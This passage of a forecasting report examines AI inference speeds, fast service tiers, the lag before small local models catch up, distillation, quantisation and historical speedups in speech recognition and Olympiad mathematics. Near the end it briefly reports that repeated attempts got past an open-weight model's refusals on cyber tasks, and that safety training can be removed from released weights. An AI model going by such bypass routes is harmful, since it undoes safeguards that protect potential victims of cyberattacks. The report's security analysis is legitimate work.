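The highest speeds have also not risen steadily. Cerebras ran Llama 3.1 70B at 2,000 tokens per second in October 2024, according to Machine Herald (2026). GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark reached about 1,000 in February 2026, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 has run at 981. Sol's 750 is lower than all three.

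The models that run at such speeds have become more capable. Ars Technica's *OpenAI sidesteps Nvidia with unusually fast coding model on plate-sized chips* describes Codex-Spark as a smaller, text-only model that OpenAI had tuned for coding. OpenAI said it outperformed the older GPT-5.1-Codex-mini on two programming benchmarks. Six months later, OpenAI's best model ran at three quarters of Codex-Spark's speed. For tasks that need both a strong model and a quick answer, that was a much bigger change than the speeds alone suggest.

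Ordinary paid services have improved more gradually. OpenAI's *Priority Processing for API Customers* guaranteed more than 50 tokens per second for GPT-5, which came out in August 2025. Its successor, *Fast mode for API Customers*, guarantees more than 80 for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a rise of about 60% in roughly a year, but two guarantees for different models don't establish a trend.

The time between a model's release and its fast version may be more useful for forecasting. It was five weeks for Sol and less than four for Astra, which Vercel lists as released on 4 September. Both cases come from one company, but they suggest that a test of a new model at standard speed can be out of date within weeks. A forecaster who finds a model five times too slow should first ask whether its developer is about to offer a faster tier.

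### Fewer tokens for the same result

Ideally, forecasts would use a record of how speed has changed at a fixed level of ability, but the speeds above come from models that differ widely in ability. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra allow a rough comparison. Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, noted that at Astra's release, Artificial Analysis gave both models the same score on its general index. According to OpenAI figures relayed by the reseller APIYI, Astra needs about 70% fewer tokens than Sol for equivalent tasks.

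Suppose, then, that Sol needs 10,000 tokens for a task and Astra 3,000.

| Service | Sol: 10,000 tokens | Astra: 3,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 185 seconds | 64 seconds |
| Ultrafast | 13 seconds | 10 seconds |

Astra, the newer model, generates tokens more slowly than Sol on both tiers but finishes the job sooner on both. At standard speed, it finishes almost three times faster. Someone who tracked only tokens per second would have recorded Astra as a step backwards.

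The saving also affects the cost of the task. OpenAI charges $50 per million output tokens for Astra at the standard rate, so the output for this task would cost 15 cents. On Ultrafast, which is six times the price, it would cost 90 cents.

The 70% figure has weaknesses. OpenAI chose the tasks, and two models with equal scores on a broad index may differ a lot on a particular task. The saving may also be smaller for real-time tasks, where a sensible user already sets the model to low effort and the responses are short. But shorter responses help on any hardware, including a phone or a robot that can't use Ultrafast.

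### Why the whole task does not get 14 times faster

Faster generation shortens only the time the model spends writing. Suppose an agent takes 10 seconds for one step, with 8 seconds spent generating output and 2 seconds spent waiting for the network, the first token and its tools. At 14 times the output speed, generation takes 0.57 seconds and the whole step takes about 2.6 seconds, which is 3.9 times faster. Even if generation were instant, the step would still take 2 seconds, so it could never be more than 5 times faster.

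In general, if generation takes up a share *g* of the original time and becomes *s* times faster, then:

overall gain = 1 ÷ (1 − *g* + *g* ÷ *s*)

When *s* is 14, a task runs 1.9 times faster if generation took half of its original time, and 8.5 times faster if generation took 95%. An agent that reasons at length between actions therefore speeds up far more with Ultrafast than one that makes many short calls to other software.

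Cerebras tested the faster service on GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks such as legal briefs and financial models. Sol on Ultrafast finished 5.6 times faster than standard Sol, with no loss of quality. If generation was 14 times faster throughout, it must have taken up 88% of the original time. Cerebras has a commercial interest in the result, but the measured speedup is well below the 14 times in the announcement.

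Cerebras also compared Sol on Ultrafast with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. Sol generated output 11 times faster and finished the test 7 times faster, in about 11 hours instead of 78. This comparison is harder to interpret because the models ran in different software and may have written different amounts.

When Aggarwal and Welleck slowed their games by a factor of 4, GPT-6 Astra solved 17% of them, and when they slowed them by a factor of 16, it solved 48%. A forecaster who relied on an announced 14-fold speedup would expect a result near 48%. But if generation took up only 80% of the time for each step, each step would be only 3.9 times faster, and 17% would be the closer estimate.

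Providers can also shorten the remaining parts. At its September conference, OpenAI announced that tool calls through its developer service had become more than 30% faster and the first token more than 45% faster, 赛博禅心 reported. If these figures mean 30% and 45% less time, and the 2 seconds in the example are split equally between tool calls and waiting for the first token, the step would take about 1.8 seconds, making it 5.5 times faster overall. OpenAI also lets GPT-6 models continue reasoning while a tool runs, so some of the waiting no longer adds to the total time.

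This is still too slow for the fastest tasks. At 750 tokens per second, the 11.5-second response in the earlier example would take about 2.2 seconds, more than twice its 1-second deadline.

### How much faster machine thought could become

People who think about the long-term future of AI disagree about how far these speeds can rise. In a 2024 post, *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, Erdil criticised the common argument that AIs must think millions of times faster than people because chips run at about a billion cycles per second and neurons fire at most about a hundred times per second.

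Erdil objects that one chip cycle does very little useful work. On NVIDIA's A100, even the smallest matrix multiplication took about 4.5 microseconds, and one that made good use of the chip took about 100 microseconds. A typical large model needed about 200 such multiplications in sequence for each token, which comes to 20 milliseconds per token, or 50 tokens per second. The chip could handle many requests in those 20 milliseconds, but this did not speed up any single line of reasoning.

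The writer Gwern takes the opposite view in *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think*, arguing that the speed Cerebras has demonstrated is nowhere near a physical limit. Cerebras ran a 70-billion-weight Llama model at 1,500 tokens per second and finished a programming task in about 1.5 seconds. Gwern lists ten ways to go faster, including programming languages that need fewer tokens, shorter reasoning, smaller and simplified models, more aggressive chip cooling, and chips with one model's weights built into the circuits. With all ten combined, Gwern would not be surprised if the task took 10 milliseconds.

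Gwern cares about this because speed can make up for a lack of intelligence. A crude robot arm can do impressive things if its controller reacts within milliseconds, and a financial trader who is slightly faster than the others can win most trades. An AI no smarter than a person could therefore have a large advantage if it thought much faster.

The 10 milliseconds are a guess. Gwern doesn't calculate how much each method would contribute, and some of them overlap, since a model that is already much smaller has less left to remove. Some would also change the model, so the faster version might not succeed where the original did with the clock stopped.

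In a comment on Erdil's post, an engineer who works on AI chips argued that dedicated hardware could run a model about a million times faster than the brain. The engineer estimated that this would take about 2,400 times as much hardware as GPT-4 was rumoured to use. One reply pointed out that a single chip that large would be more than a kilometre across, so the speed of light would limit it to about 300,000 cycles per second. The engineer answered that designers would use thousands of smaller chips with optical links, but expected companies to earn more from slower systems that many customers share.

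Speeds in 2026 support Erdil's description of ordinary service. Astra's standard speed of about 47 tokens per second is close to the 50 that Erdil calculated more than two years earlier, although the hardware has improved. Erdil's calculation assumed that the operator wants to use the chips efficiently, and chips can run a model faster if the operator gives up some of that efficiency. The 2025 paper had already calculated that a 70-billion-weight model could exceed 200 tokens per second on H100 chips. Customers who pay for Ultrafast now get 300 from Astra on NVIDIA hardware, and Sol's 750 is 15 times Erdil's 2024 figure.

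Those speeds also support Gwern's more modest claim, that the technology of 2025 left a lot of room for improvement. Astra's lower token use is an example of shorter reasoning, one of the ten methods. The larger claim remains untested. Sol on Ultrafast writes seven or eight tokens in 10 milliseconds, far too few for a program in today's programming languages. To reach Gwern's figure, developers would need much more compact output or specialised hardware of a kind that none of these services uses. Forecasters can reasonably expect tiers about ten times faster than standard in the next year or two, but a hundredfold gain would depend on methods that no provider has yet shown to work with a leading model.

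## Smaller models that run on the user's own hardware

Fast services such as Ultrafast run in data centres, and the provider decides who can use them and at what price. Users who run a model on their own computer avoid both the provider's control and the network delay, but a home computer can run only a small model. Forecasters therefore need to know how long small models take to match abilities that the best large models already have.

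In August 2025, Epoch AI found that open-weight models small enough to run on one gaming graphics card reached the scores of the world's best models 6 to 12 months after those models did. The card, NVIDIA's RTX 5090, cost less than $2,500.

### What fits on one graphics card

Epoch first calculated the largest model that each card could hold:

memory needed = weights + cache + overhead

The cache stores data about the text so far, so the model doesn't have to process it again for every token. Epoch assumed 0.54 bytes per weight, a cache of 6.6 gibibytes for 8,000 tokens, and 2 gibibytes of overhead. (A gibibyte is about 1.07 billion bytes.) The RTX 5090 has 29.8 gibibytes of memory. After the cache and overhead, 21.2 gibibytes are left, enough for about 40 billion weights. The older RTX 4090 can hold about 27 billion.

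Epoch then found the best open-weight models below the limit at each date. It fitted one straight line to their scores over time and another to the scores of the best models of any kind. The lag is the average number of months between the two lines.

| Measure | Average lag |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis's composite index | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.3 months |
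| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena (people's votes between two models' answers) | 12.4 months |

EXAONE 4.0, a model with 32 billion weights from the South Korean company LG, scored 74% on GPQA-Diamond in July 2025. OpenAI's o1 had scored 75% seven months earlier.

The lag was longest on LM Arena, the only one of the four measures based on people's preferences. Epoch warned that developers of small models are more likely to tune them to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be longer than the lag on benchmarks. The lag can also differ widely between benchmarks for the same model. In Epoch's data, Tencent's Hunyuan 4B scored 61% on GPQA-Diamond in August 2025, about the same as Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine months earlier. But it scored only 52% on MMLU-Pro, well below the 70% that Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus had reached 17 months earlier.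 Tuning could explain the difference, or a model with so few weights may reason well but store few facts.

The limit of 40 billion weights also holds only for short texts. Epoch noted that reasoning models can average 20,000 tokens per response, which would increase the cache to about 15 gibibytes. By the same calculation, the RTX 5090 would then have room for only about 25 billion weights.

### A rough check for 2026

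Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, which lists its work on the subject, includes no newer version of the graphics-card measurement. Epoch AI's general index, which combines many benchmarks, allows a rough check. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash has 35 billion weights, few enough to fit on an RTX 5090, and the version on Alibaba's own service scored 144.9 in February 2026. In Epoch AI's record of the frontier, the best model in the world scored 144.6 at the end of March 2025 and 147.1 in mid-April. The small model was therefore 10 to 11 months behind, within the range found in 2025.

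Epoch's interval for the Qwen model runs from 141 to 151, so the lag could be anywhere from about 3 to 14 months. A better small model may also have been available soon afterwards. Interconnects' *Gemma 4 and what makes an open model succeed* describes Qwen 3.5 27B as the leader among models of about that size and Google's Gemma 4 31B as its rival, but Epoch's index has no score for the Gemma model.

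People who use these models for work disagree about how good they are. In *Running local models is good now*, Boykis (2026) used a version of Gemma 4 with 26 billion weights on a 2022 Mac to reorganise a program and write tests. Boykis's impression was that it was about 75% as accurate and fast as the best hosted models. In *Local Qwen isn't a worse Opus, it's a different tool*, Ellis (2026) ran Qwen models for a small software company on a much larger professional graphics card. The card paid for itself within two or three months, but Ellis could not trust the model to work unsupervised because it invented facts and got stuck in endless loops.

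There is less evidence for phones. In *Pocket Power*, the investor Tunguz (2026) estimated that a phone-sized version of Gemma 4 matched OpenAI's GPT-4o 23 months after GPT-4o came out. This is one comparison on a few benchmarks, but phones plausibly have a longer lag than graphics cards because they have much less memory.

### Open-weight models of any size

Most of the strongest open-weight models are too large for a home computer, though anyone can run them on rented servers. From January to May 2026, the strongest open-weight models lagged the best closed models by an average of four months on Epoch AI's general index, compared with three months between 2023 and October 2025.

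The four-month lag depends on how Epoch defines catching up. For each day, Epoch took the best open-weight model and looked for the most recent date when the world's best model was not significantly better. An open model could therefore count as caught up with a somewhat lower score. If Epoch had required a higher score, the lag would have been six months. The average difference in scores was 8 points, and the frontier has been rising by about 14 points a year, which suggests a lag of about seven months.

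Lags on particular kinds of task have mostly been longer:

| Open-weight models of any size | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch's general index | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Reasoning about furniture assembly from photos (Epoch) | September 2026 | about 7 months |
| UK government cyber tests | mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch's cyber index | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The UK figures come from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the government's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On 70 short tasks, it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In simulated attacks on whole networks, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. The gap had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months that AISI measured in 2025. CAISI, the US government's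 AI testing centre, also concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for cyber tasks at its release, but still well behind the strongest closed American models.

Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports a gap of 6 to 7 months for a newer model, GLM-5.3. Epoch used different tasks from AISI, so this figure doesn't show that the gap widened again after AISI's tests. Epoch built its cyber index from about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model can construct a working attack from a known weakness.

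Adding the four-month lag to the 6 to 12 months for graphics cards would count the gap between closed and open models twice, because both lags are measured from the world's best model. Adding the cyber lag to the graphics-card lag would also be a mistake, because a small model may lose more of its ability on cyber tasks than on exam questions.

Subtracting one lag from another shows how much delay a smaller size adds only if both lags use the same index and definition. A comparison within one family of models is more reliable. Qwen 3.5 Plus has 397 billion weights and scored 146.1 on Epoch's general index, only 1.2 points more than the version with 35 billion. The frontier advances that much in about one month. The error ranges overlap, and both scores may benefit from tuning to benchmarks, so the gap in real work could be larger.

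The measured lags also depend on the benchmarks used. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) warns against measuring the gap with one fixed set of benchmarks, because each benchmark reflects the period when it was designed. A new ability may first appear on tasks that older benchmarks don't contain.

### Distillation

Epoch gives distillation as one reason why small models catch up so quickly. The large model acts as a teacher and the small one as a student:

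1. Developers collect a large number of questions or tasks.
2. The teacher answers them, usually with its reasoning written out.
3. Where they can check the answers, the developers discard the wrong ones.
4. The student reads each answer one token at a time and tries to predict the next token. After each attempt, the training program adjusts the student's weights so that the teacher's token becomes more likely.

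If the developers can see the teacher's probabilities, they can also train the student on those. Suppose the teacher gives "left" a probability of 70%, "right" 25% and "jump" 5%. Training on only the chosen answer teaches the student that "left" was correct, while training on the probabilities also teaches it that "right" was a reasonable alternative and "jump" was not.

Epoch's data allow a comparison of Qwen models with and without distillation from DeepSeek's reasoning model R1.

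| Model | GPQA-Diamond | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion weights | 47% | 70% |
| Qwen, 32 billion weights, distilled from R1 | 62% | 74% |
| Qwen, 14 billion weights, distilled from R1 | 48% | 74% |

At 32 billion weights, distillation was associated with gains of 15 points on the science questions and 4 on MMLU-Pro. The smaller student did equally well on MMLU-Pro but lost almost all of the gain on the science questions. A forecaster therefore can't assume that a student keeps the same share of every ability.

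Distillation can also make a model slower, because a student trained on a reasoning model's outputs learns to write long reasoning too. Epoch found in 2025 that reasoning models' responses were becoming five times longer each year. Newer models such as GPT-6 Astra need fewer tokens than their predecessors, so developers may be able to choose teachers that reason briefly.

### Weights with fewer bits

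Developers often release weights as 16-bit numbers, which take two bytes each. At that precision, a model with 32 billion weights needs 64 gigabytes, twice the memory of an RTX 5090. Epoch's limit assumes that users quantise the model, reducing the precision of its weights to about 4 bits, which shrinks it to about 17 gigabytes.

The software divides the weights into small blocks and finds the largest weight in each. If the largest is 0.7, the software can store every weight in the block as a whole number from −7 to 7, along with a single scale of 0.1. A weight of 0.234 is stored as 2 and later converted back to 2 × 0.1 = 0.2. The scales also take up space, so Epoch counts 0.54 bytes per weight instead of 0.5.

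The rounding loses information, and one unusually large weight can make the loss much worse. If the largest weight in the block were 7, the scale would be 1 and the weight of 0.234 would round to zero. Better methods handle such outliers separately or choose the rounding so that the model's output changes as little as possible.

How much this matters depends on the model and the task. Ellis found that Qwen's endless loops and invented facts were most noticeable after the model's precision was reduced to fit a consumer card. Loops are especially harmful under time pressure, because the model uses up the time without acting. Ellis's account is one user's experience, not a controlled comparison, but it suggests a weakness in the graphics-card lag. Epoch assumed 4-bit weights when it decided which models fit, but took their scores from existing tests, which may have used more precise weights.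 The version that people can run at home may therefore do worse than its score suggests. A forecast should use results from the compressed version on the task in question.

### Why local does not mean fast

Even without a network delay, the chip has to read the weights from memory for every token, which sets a maximum speed:

maximum output speed = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of weights read per token

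An RTX 5090 can read about 1,792 gigabytes per second from memory. A phone can read 76.8 gigabytes per second, assuming a 64-bit memory connection at 9.6 gigabits per second on each line, which is typical of recent expensive phones. The table uses Epoch's 0.54 bytes per weight.

| Device and model | Read per token | Maximum tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090, 31 billion weights, all used | 16.7 GB | 107 |
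| RTX 5090, 35 billion weights, 3 billion used per token | 1.6 GB | 1,100 |
| Phone, 8 billion weights, all used | 4.3 GB | 18 |
| Phone, 4 billion weights, all used | 2.2 GB | 36 |

Actual speeds are lower, especially in the second row, where other delays take up a larger share of the time. The chip also has to read the cache, which lowers the maximum in the first row from 107 to 75 with Epoch's cache for 8,000 tokens. Speculative decoding can raise these limits.

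Mixture-of-experts models suit home computers with enough memory but help less on phones. The one in the second row would still need about 19 gigabytes of memory to hold all 35 billion weights, more than most phones have.

At 107 tokens per second, the graphics card is about twice as fast as GPT-6 Astra's standard service and about a third as fast as its Ultrafast tier. Whether the card or Ultrafast finishes first depends on the length of the response. If Ultrafast generates 300 tokens per second after half a second of network and other delays, and the card starts immediately, the card finishes first on responses shorter than about 80 tokens. A home computer can therefore be faster than the best hosted service at a quick choice between a few moves. It may lose this advantage when inputs are long, because one card takes longer to process them than a group of data-centre chips.

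The home computer is much too slow for long reasoning. At 107 tokens per second, a response of 20,000 tokens would take more than three minutes. The benchmarks behind Epoch's lag give models time to reason, so a small model that matches last year's best scores may still need minutes to answer. The lag of 6 to 12 months therefore measures ability without a time limit. Forecasting success at normal speed requires timed tests of the small model on the actual device.

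More memory alone does not solve this. *The Era of Local AI May Finally Be Here* (Ackerman, 2026) describes new desktops and laptops for local AI whose best versions have 128 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold much larger models than a gaming card can. But a model that used 100 gigabytes of weights for every token would need a memory bandwidth of 1,000 gigabytes per second to generate even 10 tokens per second.

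An extreme example is the experimental program Colibrì. *Colibrì proof-of-concept gains frontier-level 1.5-TB AI model* (Ferreira, 2026) reported that it ran a 1.5-terabyte model on a computer with only 25 gigabytes of memory, though slowly. Almost all of the weights have to stay on a drive, which is far slower than main memory. If each token required reading 10 gigabytes from a drive at 10 gigabytes per second, a 20-token sentence would take 20 seconds. Such a program lets people run a large model at home for overnight work but not for a task with a deadline.

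### Decision models

Some small models save time by choosing an action without writing any text. A decision model receives a description of the situation and a list of possible actions, scores each action, and returns the best one. Its response time depends mainly on how long it takes to read the description and score the options.

Jev, the fast player in the tests by Pan and colleagues, is one of these models. The ten decision models they tested took 0.25 to 0.87 seconds per response, and those with a stated size had 0.4 billion to 27 billion weights. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a language model that DeepSeek promotes for its speed, took 7.7 seconds. Jev cost about one cent per task, compared with 51 cents for GPT-6.1 Sol.

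Within a family, larger models were slower. StartLux took 0.28 seconds with 4 billion weights and 0.82 seconds with 27 billion, and the two versions of Clef, from the internet company Cloudflare, took 0.31 and 0.65 seconds. But size was not the only factor, since the smallest model took 0.40 seconds, longer than the smaller versions of StartLux and Clef.

These models give up a lot for their speed. They can choose only from the actions on the list, so they can't invent a new approach, write a program or hold a conversation. They also depend on other software to describe the situation. In Pan and colleagues' games, a program calculated distances and timings and listed the legal moves. In a car or a factory, cameras and other software would have to do this, which takes time and can introduce errors. Decision models are also weaker when time is unlimited. Jev lost to Sol in five of the six paused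 games.

A decision model is therefore a plausible substitute for a slow model when people can list the useful actions in advance, such as braking or changing lanes, but a poor one when the skill lies in coming up with the action. A slow model can also write instructions for a fast one, as Sol did for Jev, but Pan and colleagues warn that the fast model could repeat a harmful instruction many times before anyone stepped in.

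### When a provider's limits no longer apply

A company that runs a model in its own data centre can limit its speed, charge more for faster service, monitor requests and ban users. Once people can download a model that is good and fast enough, they no longer need the company's permission. AISI notes that a developer permanently loses these controls when it releases the weights, because users can copy the model and run it on private computers. Users can also often undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. In AISI's tests, DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused some of the cyber tasks, but a few repeated attempts got around the refusals.

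Limits on access may also be temporary. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai gave only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3 in August 2026. By mid-October, Epoch AI listed it as the leading open-weight model, so a forecast that treated the restriction as lasting would have been wrong within about two months.

AISI points out that open weights also let organisations keep their data private, adapt the model to their own work, and rely on a version that no provider can change or withdraw. A lower price can make an ability practical even if the model is no faster. On tasks that both models solved every time, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost 28 cents per task and the older Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50.

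AISI treats the lag as time to prepare, during which defenders can use the best closed models before others have similar abilities without the safeguards. For an ability limited by speed, that time may end when a provider sells a fast enough service, when an open-weight model becomes fast enough on rented servers, or when a smaller model becomes fast enough on a home computer or phone. The order can vary by task. If a task needs only a quick decision, a small local model might meet the deadline before any hosted service does, while a task that needs long reasoning may be feasible in a data centre for years before it is feasible on a phone.

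## How speech recognition and Olympiad mathematics became fast enough

AI systems could at first transcribe telephone conversations and solve International Mathematical Olympiad problems well only with extra time. In each case, faster systems reached roughly the same standard about a year later. Much of the speedup came from better training and new methods, so a forecast based on faster computers alone would have predicted a date that was far too late.

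### The real-time factor in speech recognition

From 2002 to 2004, DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded a programme called EARS to make automatic transcripts more accurate and quicker to produce. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested the systems on news broadcasts and telephone calls and sorted them by speed. The measure of speed was the real-time factor:

real-time factor = total processing time ÷ length of the recording

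A system that needs ten hours to transcribe a one-hour recording has a real-time factor of 10, written 10x. The *Fall 2004 Rich Transcription (RT-04F) Evaluation Plan* (2004) defines four speed classes: up to 1x, up to 10x, up to 20x, and unlimited time. Teams had to add up the time used by all their processors, so they could not lower the factor by splitting the work among several computers.

NIST measured accuracy by word error rate, the number of missed, added and misrecognised words divided by the number of words in a correct transcript. *EARS STT Overview* (Woodland, 2004) lists the best results on a fixed set of English recordings that the programme used to track progress.

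| Year and time allowed | Errors, telephone calls | Errors, broadcasts |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 baseline, unlimited | 27.8% | 18.0% |
| 2003, unlimited | 17.4% | not listed |
| 2003, up to 20x | not listed | 12.3% |
| 2003, up to 10x | 18.2% | 12.7% |
| 2003, up to 1x | 25.9% | 16.4% |

The real-time systems of 2003 made fewer errors than the 2002 baseline made with unlimited time. This comparison slightly favours the newer systems, because the baseline came from one company, BBN, while the 2003 figures are the best from any team.

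Most of the reduction in processing time reduced accuracy only slightly. One of the unlimited entries, from BBN and the French laboratory LIMSI, ran at 480x and had an error rate of 17.5%. The best 10x system took about a fiftieth of that time, and its error rate was only 0.7 points higher. Going from 10x to 1x added another 7.7 points. A forecaster who had seen only the reduction to 10x would have badly underestimated the difficulty of reaching 1x.

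### How long the fast systems took to catch up

In the 2004 evaluation, IBM had the most accurate telephone system in both the 1x and the 10x class. *Advances in Speech Transcription at IBM under the DARPA EARS Program* (Chen, Kingsbury and colleagues, 2006) reports error rates of 19.0% at 1x and 15.2% at 10x. On the public test of 2003, which had slightly harder recordings, the 10x system's error rate was 16.1%. If the real-time system's error rate rose in the same proportion, it would be about 20.1% on that test, compared with 20.4% for the most accurate system of 2003. By this rough conversion, real-time transcription again took about a year to match the best slow system.

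BBN and LIMSI ran their 2003 and 2004 systems on the same recordings, which allows a more direct comparison. In *The 2004 BBN/LIMSI 20xRT English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System*, Prasad, Matsoukas and colleagues (2005) reported that the error rate fell from 17.5% to 13.5% while processing time fell from 480 to 18.3 times the length of the audio. If processors double in speed every 18 months, faster hardware alone would have taken about seven years to provide this 26-fold speed-up.

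Much of the improvement came from training data, as the programme had collected and transcribed many new telephone calls. When IBM increased its training data from 360 hours to 2,100, the error rate on the 2003 test fell from 30.2% to 25.9% in one comparison. Chen and colleagues estimated that the extra data helped about as much as their new algorithms. With more accurate models, the teams could give up some accuracy for speed and still do better than the year before.

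Researchers also organised the work differently. IBM's real-time system first made a quick transcript in 0.14 times the length of the recording, with an error rate of 28.7%. It used this to adjust to the speaker's voice, then transcribed the recording again more carefully. To save time, it compared each short slice of sound with only about a twentieth of its stored sound patterns. Saon, Zweig and colleagues (2003) had already used a quick first pass this way. On old test recordings, their real-time system compared favourably with published systems that took several hundred times the length of the recording.

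The 10x systems had time for more passes. IBM ran three models one after another, and the second and third each used the previous model's transcript to adjust to the speaker. Teams knew that this approach would not carry over to real time. In a 2003 talk about Cambridge University's systems, *Optimisation of Fast LVCSR Systems*, Evermann set a target of 1x within four years. Reaching it would require much faster computers, better models, more data, more efficient software and a simpler structure, since a real-time system could not run dozens of models.

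A system with a real-time factor of 1 also cannot necessarily produce live captions. The factor measures the amount of computing, and a system with a low factor can still have high latency. Chen and colleagues described their real-time system as suitable for analysing recordings offline. It used the whole of a speaker's side of the conversation to adjust to the voice before it began the final pass. At its measured factor of 0.92, the transcript of a ten-minute call would be ready about nine minutes after the call ended.

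Real-time systems remained less accurate than the slow systems of the same year. In 2003, the best 1x system made 42% more errors on telephone calls than the best 10x system. In 2004, IBM's 1x system made 25% more errors than its 10x system. The gap narrowed, but the slow systems kept improving too. A user who needs a fixed level of accuracy faces a lag of about a year, but someone competing with an opponent who can take more time may remain at a disadvantage for much longer.

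### From three days to 4.5 hours in mathematics

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a contest for school students with six problems, three in each of two 4.5-hour sessions. In July 2024, Google DeepMind announced that two of its systems had solved four of that year's problems. The systems scored 28 of 42 points, earning a silver-medal score one point short of gold. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem in 19 seconds. AlphaProof solved the other three but took up to three days on a single problem.

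Three days is 16 times as long as a session, so AlphaProof would have had to become at least 16 times faster to meet the students' time limit, even if it worked on all three of a session's problems at once. If it divided the session equally among them, it would have had to become 48 times faster.

AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets software check every step. It searched for a proof by trying possible steps, and Lean rejected the invalid ones. For hard problems, it also generated many variations and trained on them during the contest, which took more time. People first had to translate the problems into Lean by hand, and faster chips would not have shortened that work.

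A year later, an advanced version of Google's Gemini model with a reasoning mode called Deep Think solved five of the six problems of the 2025 contest within the students' time limit, scoring 35 points, enough for gold. OpenAI reported the same score for an experimental model under the same time limit.

Deep Think took the problems in ordinary language, without translation, and wrote its proofs the same way after exploring several lines of reasoning in parallel. But Lean could no longer check the proofs automatically, so human graders had to read them.

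AlphaProof's slow result in 2024 showed that an AI system could solve problems of this difficulty, but it gave little indication of how another system would solve them quickly. A forecaster that year would have done better to ask when any AI system would win gold within the time limit than when AlphaProof would become 16 times faster, because the fast solutions came from a different system that used a new method.

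The comparison is imperfect because the two contests used different problems, and only the medal standard stayed roughly the same. A limit of 4.5 hours also leaves plenty of time for long reasoning, so the Olympiad is weak evidence about tasks with a deadline of a second or less, such as Snake.

### Cheaper does not always mean faster

Prices for a given level of ability have fallen even faster. ARC-AGI is a set of puzzles in which the solver must work out a rule from a few examples of coloured grids. In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 model scored about 88% at an estimated $4,500 per puzzle. A year later, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported that GPT-5.2 Pro had scored 90.5% at $11.64 per puzzle, about 390 times cheaper.

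The starting price is uncertain because OpenAI never sold that version of o3. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) mentions a reported cost of $3,000. If that was also the cost per puzzle, the price fell about 260-fold.

The o3 result also shows that cost can rise much faster than waiting time. In its cheaper setting, the model made 6 attempts at each puzzle, took 1.3 minutes and scored about 76%. In the expensive setting, it made 1,024 attempts and took 13.8 minutes. The expensive setting used about 170 times as much computing but took only about 11 times as long, because many attempts can run at the same time. A later model that needs only one attempt could therefore be hundreds of times cheaper without a similar gain in speed.

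Epoch AI estimated that the price per token of models reaching a given score fell 9-fold to 900-fold per year, depending on the test and the score. In March 2023, GPT-4 scored 33% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and cost $37.50 per million tokens. By December 2024, Microsoft's Phi 4 scored 53% and cost 12 cents per million. Epoch estimated that the price per token for matching GPT-4 on these questions fell 40-fold per year. It warned that the fastest declines were recent and might not last.

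Gundlach and colleagues found a decline of only 5-fold to 10-fold per year for the models that offered the best scores for their price. They give three reasons for the difference:

- They measured the cost of running a whole benchmark, so a model that writes more tokens costs more even if each token is cheap.
- Their data begin in April 2024 and leave out the first years of the market, when prices may have fallen faster.
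- They included almost ten times as many models per benchmark.

They also found that prices fell at very different rates for different levels of ability. On GPQA-Diamond, the price fell 31-fold per year for the highest scores and only 1.7-fold for the lowest. On a test of software engineering, they had too little data to tell whether the price had fallen.

The number of tokens affects cost and latency differently. For example, two hypothetical models both generate 50 tokens per second and give equally good answers, but the newer one reasons for longer.

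| | Older model | Newer model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens | $40 | $1 | 40 times cheaper |
| Tokens per answer | 500 | 2,500 | 5 times more |
| Cost per answer | 2 cents | 0.25 cents | 8 times cheaper |
| Time per answer | 10 seconds | 50 seconds | 5 times slower |

The price in this example fell 40-fold by Epoch's measure and 8-fold by Gundlach and colleagues' measure. However, a user with a 15-second deadline could use only the older model.

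Providers also charge more for faster service, as OpenAI does for Ultrafast. Because price and speed trade off, Gundlach and colleagues used the cheapest provider of each model, so their trend describes the services that users who need speed are least likely to choose. They estimate that better algorithms, excluding the effects of cheaper hardware and competition, reduce prices about 3-fold per year. Some of those improvements, such as smaller models, should also reduce latency, but a forecaster can't convert a price trend into a speed trend without timing the models.

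### The cases that people do not remember

Speech recognition and Olympiad mathematics are well-known cases partly because the fast systems succeeded. If people mostly write about successes, past cases will make the transition from too slow to fast enough look more reliable than it is.

Suppose AI systems succeed slowly at 20 tasks, and within five years faster systems succeed at 10 of them. If people write about nine of those 10 and only one of the other 10, a later reader will find 10 cases and conclude that 90% of slow successes become fast within five years, when the true figure is 50%. The typical lag will also look too short, because tasks that are still too slow have no end date and so are left out of the average.

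Well-documented cases of an AI ability that stayed too slow to be useful are hard to find. This is only weak evidence that such cases are rare, because researchers have little reason to keep measuring a system that nobody uses. They may lose their funding, move to a new benchmark or abandon the method.

The speech programme's plan called for an error rate of 5.6% on telephone calls in real time by 2007. In the first year, the best error rate with unlimited time fell from 27.8% to 17.4%. If it had kept falling by the same proportion each year, it would have reached 5.6% in about two and a half more years. But the programme ended early, so its yearly tests never showed whether a real-time system could meet the target. Computers did not match professional transcribers' 5.9% error rate on another standard set of telephone calls until 2016. The comparison is rough because the recordings were different,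 but it shows that one year of rapid progress can be a poor basis for a forecast.

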